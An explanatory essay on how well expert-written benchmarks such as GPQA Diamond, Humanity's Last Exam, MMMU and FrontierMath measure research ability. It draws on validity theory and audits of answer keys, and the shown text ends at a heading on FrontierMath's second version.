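# How well expert-written reasoning and multimodal benchmarks measure the ability to do research

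## The benchmarks, how they are made and how they are scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that researchers use to compare AI models. The best-known benchmarks for language models look like school exams. They have a few hundred or a few thousand questions, each with one right answer, and the score is the percentage of a model's answers that match the answer key. AI companies publish these scores when they release a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). When scientists and mathematicians write the questions and find them hard themselves, many readers take a high score as a sign that the model can do research, or something close to it.

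Research capability is the ability to choose questions, design and run studies, judge results and produce new findings. An exam score might be strong evidence of that ability or hardly any, depending largely on how the exam was made, including who wrote the questions and which ones the makers discarded. Four benchmarks come up often in this debate: GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMMU (with its harder successor MMMU-Pro) and FrontierMath.

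Test makers keep needing harder questions because models keep improving. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2026) point out in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models passed 90% on the older Massive Multitask Language Understanding test (MMLU). Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and runs many of these tests, describes the classic benchmark as text only, easy to grade, short in time horizon and set in a field where human experts still beat the models. MMMU is not text only, but all four benchmarks are easy to grade, and this shapes nearly everything else about them.

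### GPQA Diamond

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. David Rein and seven colleagues built the benchmark from 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. People at PhD level in a question's field get 65% right, according to Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a documentation page in a UK government library of ready-made AI tests. Skilled people from outside the field get 34% even with web access, which is why the questions are called "Google-proof".

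Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that Epoch AI describes as higher-quality and challenging. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a leaderboard page from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, shows the 65% alongside Diamond and a current top score of about 96%. The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the 65% is for the full set of questions that Rein's team collected, not the 198 in Diamond.

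Blind guessing scores 25% on average. In Epoch AI's version, the model must give its choice in the form "Answer: B", and a reply in any other form scores zero. This has put some weaker models below the guessing rate; Yi-34B-Chat, an older open model, averaged 15%. Epoch runs most models 16 times and averages the results, but its figures can still differ widely from a developer's. In October 2024 Anthropic reported 65% for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch's 16 runs averaged 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch attributes this ten-point gap to differences in settings, which are part of the harness (the prompts, tools, settings and software through which a tester runs a model).

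In the talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Anka Reuel noted that the stated goal of GPQA was to study scalable oversight, which is how people can supervise AI systems on questions those people cannot answer themselves. Such a study needs questions that outsiders cannot check, and GPQA supplies them. It was Anthropic and other developers, rather than Rein's team, who presented GPQA scores as evidence of "graduate level reasoning", including the 87% Anthropic reported when it released Claude Opus 4.5.

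### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 public questions in more than a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, and physics, chemistry, biology and medicine together make up another 27%. The rest covers subjects such as engineering, law, chess and classical ballet. About 14% of the questions include an image, such as a Roman tombstone whose Palmyrene script the model has to translate. About a quarter are multiple choice, with at least five options, and the others require a short exact answer.

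One text question, filed under ecology, is about a small oval bone that hummingbirds have on each side of the tail. The bone sits in the sheet of tendon that attaches a tail muscle, the depressor caudae. The contributor asks, "How many paired tendons are supported by this sesamoid bone?" The answer must be a number.

Contributors had to submit each question with its answer, a detailed rationale, the subject, and their name and institution. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question was accepted. The submission platform then tested each question on frontier models. It gave questions without an image to six models: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview. GPT-4o also marked the answers at this stage. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got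 it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed this stage, from more than 70,000 attempts.

The next stage was human review, and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the later journal paper, reproduces the instructions for it. Each question got one to three reviews from people with a graduate degree in the field, who scored it from 0 (discard) to 5 and helped the contributor improve it. The organisers estimated that each review would take three to five minutes. Reviewers had to check that the answer looked plausible, but did not have to verify the solution if that would take more than five minutes. For the hummingbird question, five minutes is enough to judge whether the wording is precise, but probably not enough to establish the number of tendons. In a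 second round, organisers and the more thorough reviewers went through the questions again, using the earlier feedback. The process reduced about 6,000 candidates to the 2,500 public questions plus a held-out set, which the organisers keep private so that developers cannot train models on it.

After release, the organisers paid for error reports and looked for answer leakage, in which a model gets the answer without solving the task, for example by finding it online during the test. They reran the questions on models with search tools, picked out those a model got right only with search, and removed the ones a person could easily find on the web.

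To run a model on HLE today, a tester prompts it for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. A second model, originally OpenAI's o3-mini, acts as the judge. It receives the question, the reply and the reference answer, extracts the final answer from the reply and decides whether the two answers match, allowing a small margin for numerical problems. Its instructions forbid it to solve the problem or to argue for a different answer. For the hummingbird question the judge only has to compare two numbers, but other comparisons take more work. In an example from the preprint, the reference answer was cos(π/n) / [2(1 + cos(π/n))] and the model had written cot(π/n) / [2 cot(π/2n)]. The judge used the half-angle identity cot(π/2n) = (1 + cos(π/n)) / sin(π/n), cancelled the sines and marked the reply correct. The explanation does not count towards the score. The stated confidence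 goes into a separate figure, the calibration error, which is large when a model claims to be 90% sure of its answers but gets few of them right.

At release, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1 scored 8.0% on HLE, but the questions had been selected partly because these models failed them. Phan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They add that the scores were above zero mainly because models answer inconsistently from one run to the next, and that small changes near zero are not a reliable sign of progress. The filter also cannot separate hard questions from those with wrong answer keys, because models are marked wrong on both. The low early scores are therefore weaker evidence of a gap between models and experts than they seemed. Later models, which were not used in the selection, are a fairer test of the questions.

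HLE's makers claim less for a high score than the benchmark's name suggests. The preprint presented HLE as the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind, and the journal version dropped the word "final". Both versions state that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions and knowledge at the cutting edge of science, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

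### MMMU and MMMU-Pro

MMMU, the Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning benchmark, tests multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) describes 11,550 questions across 30 university subjects, from art and business to medicine and engineering. About 50 university students, including co-authors, collected the questions from exams, quizzes, textbooks and online sources, and wrote new ones where necessary. MMMU is therefore closer to a large sample of what universities ask their own students than to an expert-written benchmark.

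The team left out law and linguistics because too few questions in those subjects depend on pictures. It was also worried about contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data, so it advised the collectors to prefer questions whose answers were in a separate document or at the back of the book. The collectors gathered about 13,000 questions, and the team removed duplicates and the roughly 10% it judged very easy.

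In MMMU's final set, 94% of the questions are multiple choice, usually with four options. A script searches each reply for a number or a concluding phrase and compares it with the answer key. If it finds no valid answer to a multiple-choice question, it picks an option at random, so a garbled reply has about one chance in four of earning the point, whereas Epoch's GPQA script would give it no point. The human comparison used 90 final-year college students, three per subject, who could consult textbooks but not the internet. They scored between 76.2% and 88.6%. The paper calls these students "human experts", so when a company announces that a model has beaten experts on MMMU, it may mean that the model outscored them.

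A typical question shows a political cartoon in which a standing figure represents the Grange, an American farmers' organisation founded in the late 19th century. The test-taker must choose whether Western farmers, urban immigrants, wealthy industrialists or middle-class managers gave the Grange its strongest support. Anyone who knows what the Grange was can choose the farmers without looking at the cartoon, as the text-only model Llama-3-70B Instruct did.

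Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built *MMMU-Pro* to exclude MMMU questions that models can answer without the image. They gave four text-only models each question ten times, and removed it if at least three of the models answered correctly more than five times. From the remaining questions they selected 1,800, 60 per subject, and raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the extra options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and people checked the result in two rounds, discarding 70 questions whose link to the image was weak, which left 1,730. To make a second version of the benchmark, annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varying fonts and backgrounds, and took a screenshot or photograph. In this version the model receives only that picture, with no separate text.

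The MMMU-Pro score is the simple average of the scores on its two versions. In 2024, GPT-4o got 54.0% with ten options and 49.7% on the screenshots, for an overall score of 51.9%. The extra options alone lower the expected score from random guessing from about 25% to about 13%. MMMU-Pro estimates human scores from the students' earlier answers to MMMU, without testing a new group of people.

MMMU borrows the notion of "Expert AGI", an AI system at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults over a broad range of tasks. It argues that such a system should do well on the benchmark, which makes a high score necessary for Expert AGI but, as the paper states, not sufficient. MMMU-Pro makes the narrower claim that it tests more strictly whether a model understands images and text together. It acknowledges that some statistical shortcuts may remain.

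### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the closest of the four to research, at least in subject matter. Epoch AI commissioned original problems from professional mathematicians. More than 60 took part, according to *Epoch AI Unveils FrontierMath* on the technology news site InfoQ, and the development team included a Fields Medal winner. Epoch AI groups the problems by difficulty. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones that would suit an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics.

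FrontierMath began with 300 problems in the lower tiers and 50 in Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version, which corrected or removed 42% of the problems and left 295 in the lower tiers and 43 in Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Only twelve of the 338 are public, and Epoch normally reports scores on the private ones. OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark, has exclusive access to part of it. In the first version, it had access to 28 of 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, while Epoch held back the other 20.

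A model can reason and run Python code within a limit of one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), but it has to submit its answer once it reaches 660,000. It submits a short Python function that takes no input and returns the answer, often an integer or a symbolic expression. The function has 30 seconds to run. A correct result earns one point and anything else earns zero. This scoring lets Epoch use difficult mathematics without paying a mathematician to read every solution, but nobody marks the argument that led to the answer.

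Epoch says a typical FrontierMath problem would take a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest would take days. A model that gets the answer has not necessarily done what the researcher would do in that time. Whatever the model, a correct number can come from a proof, from a pattern that held in small cases, or from a good guess, and the score is the same. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* draws on its writer's experience of composing competition problems with numerical answers, and reports that such problems tend to fall into familiar patterns. It also notes that OpenAI's o3-mini scored 32% on FrontierMath with tools but, in the writer's judgement, did worse on competition proofs than the writer had in ninth grade. That comparison is anecdotal, and the model is long out of date.

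### Short questions and the work of research

When a question has a known answer, someone has already done the research behind it. For the question about the hummingbird's tail bone, an anatomist had to decide that the bone was worth studying, obtain and dissect specimens, tell real structures from damaged ones, and decide how many birds to examine before trusting the pattern. The anatomist may also have spent weeks on a first idea that proved wrong, and then had to write up the findings and face colleagues' objections. The exam question asks only for the final result, and it tells the examinee that an answer exists, that it is a number and that it concerns tendons. HLE's reviewers were told to give zero to questions that asked for a proof, an explanation or a theory, because no automatic judge could mark the answers properly, yet these are a large part of what researchers produce. Mathematical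 research also has qualities that an answer key cannot capture. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a separate collection of unsolved problems, chosen because they interest mathematicians in their own right and have resisted serious attempts. In a commentary that Epoch AI published with the collection, one contributor asks of any solution whether its methods are new and whether they help with other problems, and warns that its importance may take decades to become clear.

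Psychologists and educators distinguish several kinds of test validity. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, so calling GPQA a test of "graduate level reasoning" is a claim about its construct validity. Content validity is the degree to which a test's tasks cover the parts of the ability that matter, and all four benchmarks lack most of the parts of research described above. Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores agree with, or predict, performance on the real task. A test with poor coverage can still predict well, as a short vocabulary quiz might predict success at university, so establishing criterion validity requires comparing scores with actual work. Yue and colleagues (2023) concede that they have no direct mapping from an MMMU score to a rank among skilled adults.

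## What it takes to argue from a score to research ability

Going from "this model scores 90% on an expert exam" to "it can do research" takes four steps. First, the marks on individual answers have to add up to a sound score. Second, the score has to reflect how the model would do on other questions of the same kind. Third, doing well on such questions has to go with doing well at research. Fourth, someone has to act on the conclusion, for instance by giving the model a share of a laboratory's work. Each step rests on its own assumptions, and good evidence for one does not support the others.

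Getting from answers to a score assumes that the answer key is right, that the marking method accepts correct answers and rejects wrong ones, and that the harness lets the model perform as well as it can. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's GPQA results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet differ by ten points, which suggests how much the harness alone can affect a score. Specialists can check the key by solving the questions again without seeing it, people can check the marking by re-marking a sample of the automatic judgements, and testers can check the harness by rerunning the model under other settings.

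Inferring a model's ability on similar questions from its score assumes that the exam is a fair sample of some larger set and that the model had no special help with this sample. If the questions were a random sample, the standard error of a score p on n questions would be √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error would be about 2.1 percentage points, giving a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 94%. For the same score on the 43 problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, the interval would be about 9 points either way. However, the questions were not drawn at random. Contributors wrote what they could think of, and HLE's filter then removed most of what older models could answer. The formula therefore omits a larger source of uncertainty, since it is unclear what set of questions the sample represents. A direct test is to write new questions to the same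 specification, keep them private and see whether the score holds.

The argument from a score to research ability depends mostly on the assumption that whoever can answer exam questions can also do research. This is often safe enough to assume of people, because someone who can answer graduate questions in anatomy has normally spent years around laboratories and picked up other skills there. A model acquires its exam knowledge differently, so it may not have those other skills. One of the eight researchers interviewed for Owen (2024), *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, described a difficulty that doesn't show up in exam scores. If an AI agent tries out a method and reports that it failed, the researcher has to know whether the method is bad or the agent made a mistake, and research has no answer key to settle this. Testing the assumption means giving real research to models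 whose exam scores are known, having experts judge the results, and checking whether the higher scorers do better work.

Whether to act on the conclusion depends on how the model will be used. A model that does good research on average may be unfit for a job in which one undetected error is very expensive, and someone has to set the threshold for a good enough score. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfectly measured property can lead to an invalid claim if that threshold does not suit the situation. The paper adds that Article 51 of the EU AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, so a bad inference can have legal effects. The evidence for this decision comes from watching people use the model and recording the time they save and the errors they miss.

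Faults in different steps can also push a score in opposite directions. Wrong entries in an answer key mostly lower a strong model's score, while questions that appeared in its training data raise it, so a plausible score of 90% may reflect both errors.

### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists have argued about such inferences for seventy years, mostly over tests of personality and intelligence. The term "construct validity" came from an American Psychological Association committee that worked from 1950 to 1954 on what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) explained the idea for cases where no available criterion fully captures the quality of interest. They call such a quality a construct, meaning an attribute that the tester assumes people have and expects to see reflected in their performance.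 One of their examples is "ability to plan experiments".

They imagine a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat on hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is only used to predict sweating. But if someone claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations have to be considered, such as that it measures academic ambition. The investigator therefore collects more data and finds that the test correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims, which fits anxiety rather than ambition.

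Cronbach and Meehl call the system of laws around a construct a nomological network. The laws may connect observable quantities with each other, constructs with observables, or constructs with other constructs, and at least some must involve observables. On this account, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. When two tests that should agree do not, either test or the theory could be wrong, and the disagreement alone does not show which.

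The same paper shows how correlations can limit the possible share of variation in test scores that reflects the construct. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation that two measures share. Suppose that a proposed test of creativity correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. Then at least 0.40² = 16% of the reliable variation in the scores has nothing to do with creativity, so the creative share is at most 84%. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that calls for creativity, a tentative lower limit for that share is 0.60² = 36%. The same reasoning applies to an exam benchmark, with research capability in place of creativity and recall of published facts in place of arithmetic knowledge.

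Cronbach and Meehl also argue that a test can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves both a pupil's score and the pupil's work in school, but that it is a poor measure if coaching raises only the score. Similarly, when a developer trains a model on exam-style questions, the model's score may rise with or without an improvement in its ability to do research.

Samuel Messick, from 1989, and later Michael Kane moved the discussion of validity from the test to what people conclude from it. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, describes their account as making validity depend on the evidence and assumptions that connect a score to its interpretation and use. Messick also included the ethical consequences of using the score. The four steps from answers to decision form an argument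 for such a connection. One advantage of this view is that two claims based on the same score can get different verdicts. Salaudeen and colleagues note that several professional bodies in educational and psychological testing endorse the general view. Critics, including Denny Borsboom, reply that validity then covers so much that nobody can say where a tester establishes it.

*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) reduces validity to two conditions. The attribute being measured must exist, and variations in it must cause variations in the test result. A mercury thermometer meets both, since temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury expand or contract.

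Suppose that, across many models, exam scores correlate strongly with the quality of research. The three accounts treat this result differently. For Cronbach and Meehl, it is support, and the next step is to test other predictions, including which abilities the score should not correlate with. Under Kane's approach, the correlation counts as support if it holds for the particular use someone has in mind. For Borsboom and colleagues, it doesn't settle the main question, which is whether research capability exists in the models and produces the scores.

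Freiesleben, a philosopher at LMU Munich, argues that the network account suits language models best. The causal account requires proof that reasoning is a real attribute inside a model, and it is unclear what that would mean. Researchers who study the insides of models have found mechanisms for narrow things like the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, but have not shown a robust match for anything as broad as reasoning. Messick's and Kane's account avoids that problem but gives little help in defining reasoning, and Kane accepts that claims about theoretical constructs typically need a network underneath. The network account is also more practical for models than for people, because it is easy to run one model on many benchmarks but hard to get the same people to take tests of many different constructs.

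In Freiesleben's procedure, researchers draw the network before they write any benchmark. For reasoning, they start from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported model of human abilities in which narrow tasks, such as continuing a number sequence, make up broad capabilities, such as reasoning, and a general factor explains why the capabilities correlate. Researchers build a benchmark for each task, combine the results in a weighted average, and then look at the pattern across models. Reasoning scores should rise with working-memory scores and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the data contradict the theory, researchers should often doubt the benchmark first.

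Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and this applies especially to language models because newer and larger models tend to be better at almost everything. Exam scores and research performance could therefore rise together for years without either depending on the other. A developer could then raise a model's score by training it heavily on exam questions without improving its research, and the earlier correlation would not have predicted this. Freiesleben answers that any causal structure would show up in correlations, so a network that fits the data is at least a necessary condition for such a structure. On this view, the fit partly justifies using words such as "reasoning" for models even without a causal structure. This is a fair defence of the vocabulary, but it is weak support for telling a laboratory that a model can do research, because the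 laboratory will rely on everything that phrase implies when applied to a person.

Good networks are also scarce. Schimmack finds in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's 1955 advice to quantify validity with them, so the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that psychology worked with "crude, half-explicit formulations". For AI, Salaudeen and colleagues call an explicit network a missing piece.

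### Fitting the evidence to the claim

Without a network, researchers can still make smaller claims and support them properly. Salaudeen and colleagues first ask whether a claim is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which cannot. Accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook is a criterion, and mathematical reasoning is a construct. They then ask whether the benchmark measures the very thing in the claim and, if not, whether the inference has to pass through a construct. The wider the gap between measurement and claim, the more evidence the claim needs. Besides content, criterion and construct validity, they consider external validity, which is whether a result holds in other settings, and consequential validity, which concerns the real effects of using the test.

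Their main example is GPQA, and for brevity they use only the evidence in the benchmark's own paper. The most modest claim is that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA tests this directly, and having experts write the questions helps support the claim. Some topics may be missing, though, and the GPQA paper did not compare the benchmark with other multiple-choice science tests.

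A claim about scientific questions in general needs more evidence, ideally a correlation with real graduate exams. The GPQA paper used the accuracy of human experts as an outside standard, but it had no evidence that a model's GPQA score predicts its later performance on anything. Arguing from a GPQA score to skill at medical diagnosis requires evidence that scientific reasoning carries over to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning carries over to diagnosis. The claim that GPQA shows general reasoning has even weaker support. The paper had not compared GPQA scores with other tests of reasoning, and it remained unclear how much of a score came from reasoning rather than specialist knowledge and memory.

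The claim that a model "can do research" goes at least as far beyond an exam score as the claim that it can reason in general, and it can mean two things. It can mean that the model will complete a given kind of project to a standard that experts accept, which is a criterion that trials on real work can measure. It can also mean that the model has a general capability that will carry over to projects nobody has tried yet, which is a construct. Many decisions require only the first. Salaudeen and colleagues take from the measurement scholars Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen the view that a test can be valid for a use if it reliably predicts the outcome, even when people disagree about the ability behind it. Freiesleben would first settle what the construct means. For a laboratory with a specific job in mind, reliable prediction is more useful than a settled definition, as long as the next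 model resembles the ones already tested. If training methods change, someone has to check the prediction again.

When a score will inform a decision, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend setting the acceptable risk beforehand and asking for more evidence where more harm is possible. A claim about reasoning needs independent replication if the model will sort patients by urgency, but much less evidence if it will solve puzzles in a game. Their framework does not specify how to weigh one kind of evidence against another. They describe their grades for the GPQA claims, which range from "reasonable" to "insufficient", as subjective, so two careful readers could grade the same claim differently.

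### What 445 benchmark papers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how often benchmark makers supply this kind of evidence. The review started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three machine learning conferences and 2020 to 2024 for three on language processing. A keyword search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. After a check against human labels on 50 articles, GPT-4o mini screened these for relevance and passed 522. Finally, 29 experts read the articles in their own areas and kept 445.

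The coding scheme records a benchmark's phenomenon, task and metric, and the claims its makers base on the results. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. One expert coded each article, and a second mapped the responses onto a simpler list of options for the statistics. The team repeated the review for 46 randomly chosen articles. The average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a fair number of the codes depend on the reviewer.

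| What the benchmark papers did | Share | Step in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Defined the phenomenon | 78.2% | Exam to research |
| Used a contested definition (among those that gave one) | 47.8% | Exam to research |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% | Exam to research |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% | Exam to research |
| Used random sampling for at least some items | 17.1% | Score to similar questions |
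| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16.0% | Score to similar questions |
| Scored at least partly by exact match | 81.3% | Answers to score |

Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, and 31.2% made a comparison with a more realistic setting. The second comparison matters more for claims about research, because a human score on the same exam doesn't measure performance outside it.

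Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. They say benchmark makers should define the phenomenon they are measuring precisely, measure its components separately, and keep other abilities out of the score, for example by letting a model try again when only its answer format was wrong. The questions should also represent the whole range of the task. For example, problems from AIME, an American competition that bans calculators, use numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so success on them does not predict success with larger numbers. They also recommend that makers who reuse an older dataset report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.

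The other four recommendations cover steps around and after scoring. Benchmark makers should prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping a held-out set. They should also report sample sizes and uncertainty, and compare models statistically. They should study the errors, because if models fail for reasons unrelated to the phenomenon, the benchmark is measuring something else. Finally, they should justify each choice from definition to claim. Applying the list to GSM8K, Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid for school mathematics, though they think contamination is a likely factor in its rising scores. They are more cautious about extending the interpretation from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

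These percentages describe the literature as a whole and are weak evidence about any single benchmark. A paper with no section on validity may still present an excellent test. Reviewers who read a paper without solving the questions would not notice a faulty answer key, even if the paper discusses validity at length. If a paper does not mention contamination, that is no evidence that models have seen its questions. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without formal peer review, and its search ended before HLE appeared in 2025. Judging GPQA or HLE requires examining the questions, the answer key and the models' answers.

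### Checking an exam against a list of research tasks

Content validity is the easiest part of the argument to check on paper. Cronbach and Meehl's method is to define the universe of items that matters, then sample from it systematically. For research, this requires a list of what researchers do. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first draft of such a list for AI research, and divides the research work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks. It is named after O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and skills in about 1,000 jobs. The closest job in that database has entries as broad as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which would fit almost anything an AI engineer does.

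Epoch AI's team compiled its list of tasks from earlier literature and brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry from a technology research institute, lists these as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. Each task has a rating for how far current AI automates it, from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). Epoch AI intends the list partly to help readers interpret benchmarks. When a score rises, the list should show which parts of the job the improvement covers and which it does not.

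To use it on an exam, a reviewer would mark which tasks each question exercises. One group of tasks under Run is monitoring, which means watching training runs, catching problems as they emerge and fixing them. An exam question might describe a run whose error rate has suddenly jumped, list the settings and ask for the most likely cause. Answering it takes knowledge that a person monitoring runs also needs. But the test-taker starts out knowing there is a problem, which a person monitoring the run would have to notice among many harmless fluctuations. The test-taker also doesn't have to make the repair, which would show whether the diagnosis was right. The other tasks under Run are keeping large computing clusters working and keeping deployed models available to users. A written question can test facts about this work, but answering it doesn't involve doing the work.

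Decide is not tested, since the question writer has already chosen the problem. A question might partly test Design by asking which of five experiments would separate two hypotheses, but the examinee then picks a plan rather than drawing one up. FrontierMath tests Build slightly, because the model can write and run short Python programs. Analyze is covered best, since many exam questions supply some information and ask what follows from it, although the information is usually tidy and relevant. Communicate is not graded, even on HLE, which asks for an explanation.

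Some research tasks matter more or take longer than others, so counting the tasks an exam covers is not enough. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 described forming hypotheses and planning as vital but fairly quick, and coding and debugging as similarly important but much slower. An exam could cover half the tasks on the list and still miss those that take up most of the working hours, or the few decisions that determine whether a project succeeds. A reviewer would therefore need to weight each task separately for time and importance, and update both weights as AI tools change the work.

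The list is also incomplete. It describes AI companies, so an anatomist would need a different one, and Epoch AI warns that future systems may make progress by routes that do not resemble human research. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* offers a broader starting point for professional work in general. It screens 12,464 task statements from the government database, keeps 8,372 and derives 18 types of work activity from them. A reviewer could check a professional exam against these types in the same way.

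## Audits of questions and answer keys

In recent years, several groups have rechecked the questions and answer keys of well-known exams. They found that between a sixth and two fifths of the questions on HLE and FrontierMath had faults, depending on the exam and what they counted as a fault.

### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, found HLE's chemistry and biology questions puzzling and checked them in mid-2025. The sample was the 321 text-only questions in those subjects (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). The company's literature agent and independent specialists compared the answers with published research. About half of the answers had support in the literature, and another 20% or so were "nuanced", meaning the verdict depended on how one read the question. FutureHouse estimated that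 peer-reviewed work directly contradicted the remaining 29%, with a 95% interval of ±3.7 points.

A forum post, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* (2025), reproduces several of FutureHouse's cases. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002 as a share of terrestrial matter, and the answer key gives oganesson. Only five atoms of oganesson have ever existed, it is predicted to be a solid, and published lists of the Earth's noble gases omit it. Another question asks what adult snakeflies have been recorded eating, and the key gives nectar. FutureHouse found no record of this but acknowledged that there might be one that keyword searches would miss. The case against nectar is clearly weaker than the case against oganesson, but FutureHouse argued that such a question still lacks the single, objectively correct answer that HLE's own reviewers were supposed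 to require.

Phan and colleagues, who created HLE, then ran two audits of 300 questions and report an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% overall and about 18% on biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would rise to 25% if a single dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method. This change in the rule accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points between the two estimates, and 25% is just below FutureHouse's interval. The remaining difference could come from the different mix of subjects, or from FutureHouse's literature search, which can find a contrary paper that no reviewer remembers.

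The makers also argue that such disagreement is normal in difficult fields, and that physicians often disagree about complex health questions. This is a reasonable defence of the contributors, but it does little to justify the score, because an exam that accepts only one answer per question can't credit the other side of an unresolved dispute.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 public questions. It is a project of the Chinese company Alibaba and its Qwen model team. Outside specialists first judged each question, answer and rationale. Several frontier models then attempted each question eight times, and in-house experts weighed both kinds of evidence. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two independent teams proposed corrections to those that looked repairable, and a final group of experts chose between the corrections or combined them,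 producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain".

This does not amount to an error rate of 73%, because some of the 1,143 revisions changed only the rationale, which doesn't affect a model's score, and the team passed a question only on positive evidence that it was sound. Model scores give a better estimate. Zhai and colleagues ran models on the text-only questions before and after revision, and reported separate results for those whose question or answer they had changed.

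| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
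| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

If only the revised questions changed the score, dividing a model's gain on the full set by its gain on the revised questions gives their share of the set. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the revised questions, which gives 26%. Four other models also give 26%, and the last two give 24% and 29%. So roughly a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that could change whether an answer was marked correct, which is between the makers' figure and FutureHouse's. This estimate includes questions whose wording needed repair but whose answers didn't change, and it excludes any faults that remain in the uncertain questions.

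The share of those uncertain questions varies by subject. Among the questions that failed the first check, the auditors called 38% of the biology and medicine answers plainly wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they labelled about two thirds to three quarters of the answers uncertain, so there is no good error rate for those parts of HLE.

Some corrections also involve judgement. One question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. It asked for the expected acceptance rate when the draft and target are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round the two calculations differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, because the acceptance probability is the target's probability for a word divided by the draft's, capped at 1. The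 new answer is right about the algorithm, but an engineer who had seen the real system run might have defended the old one.

### FrontierMath's second version

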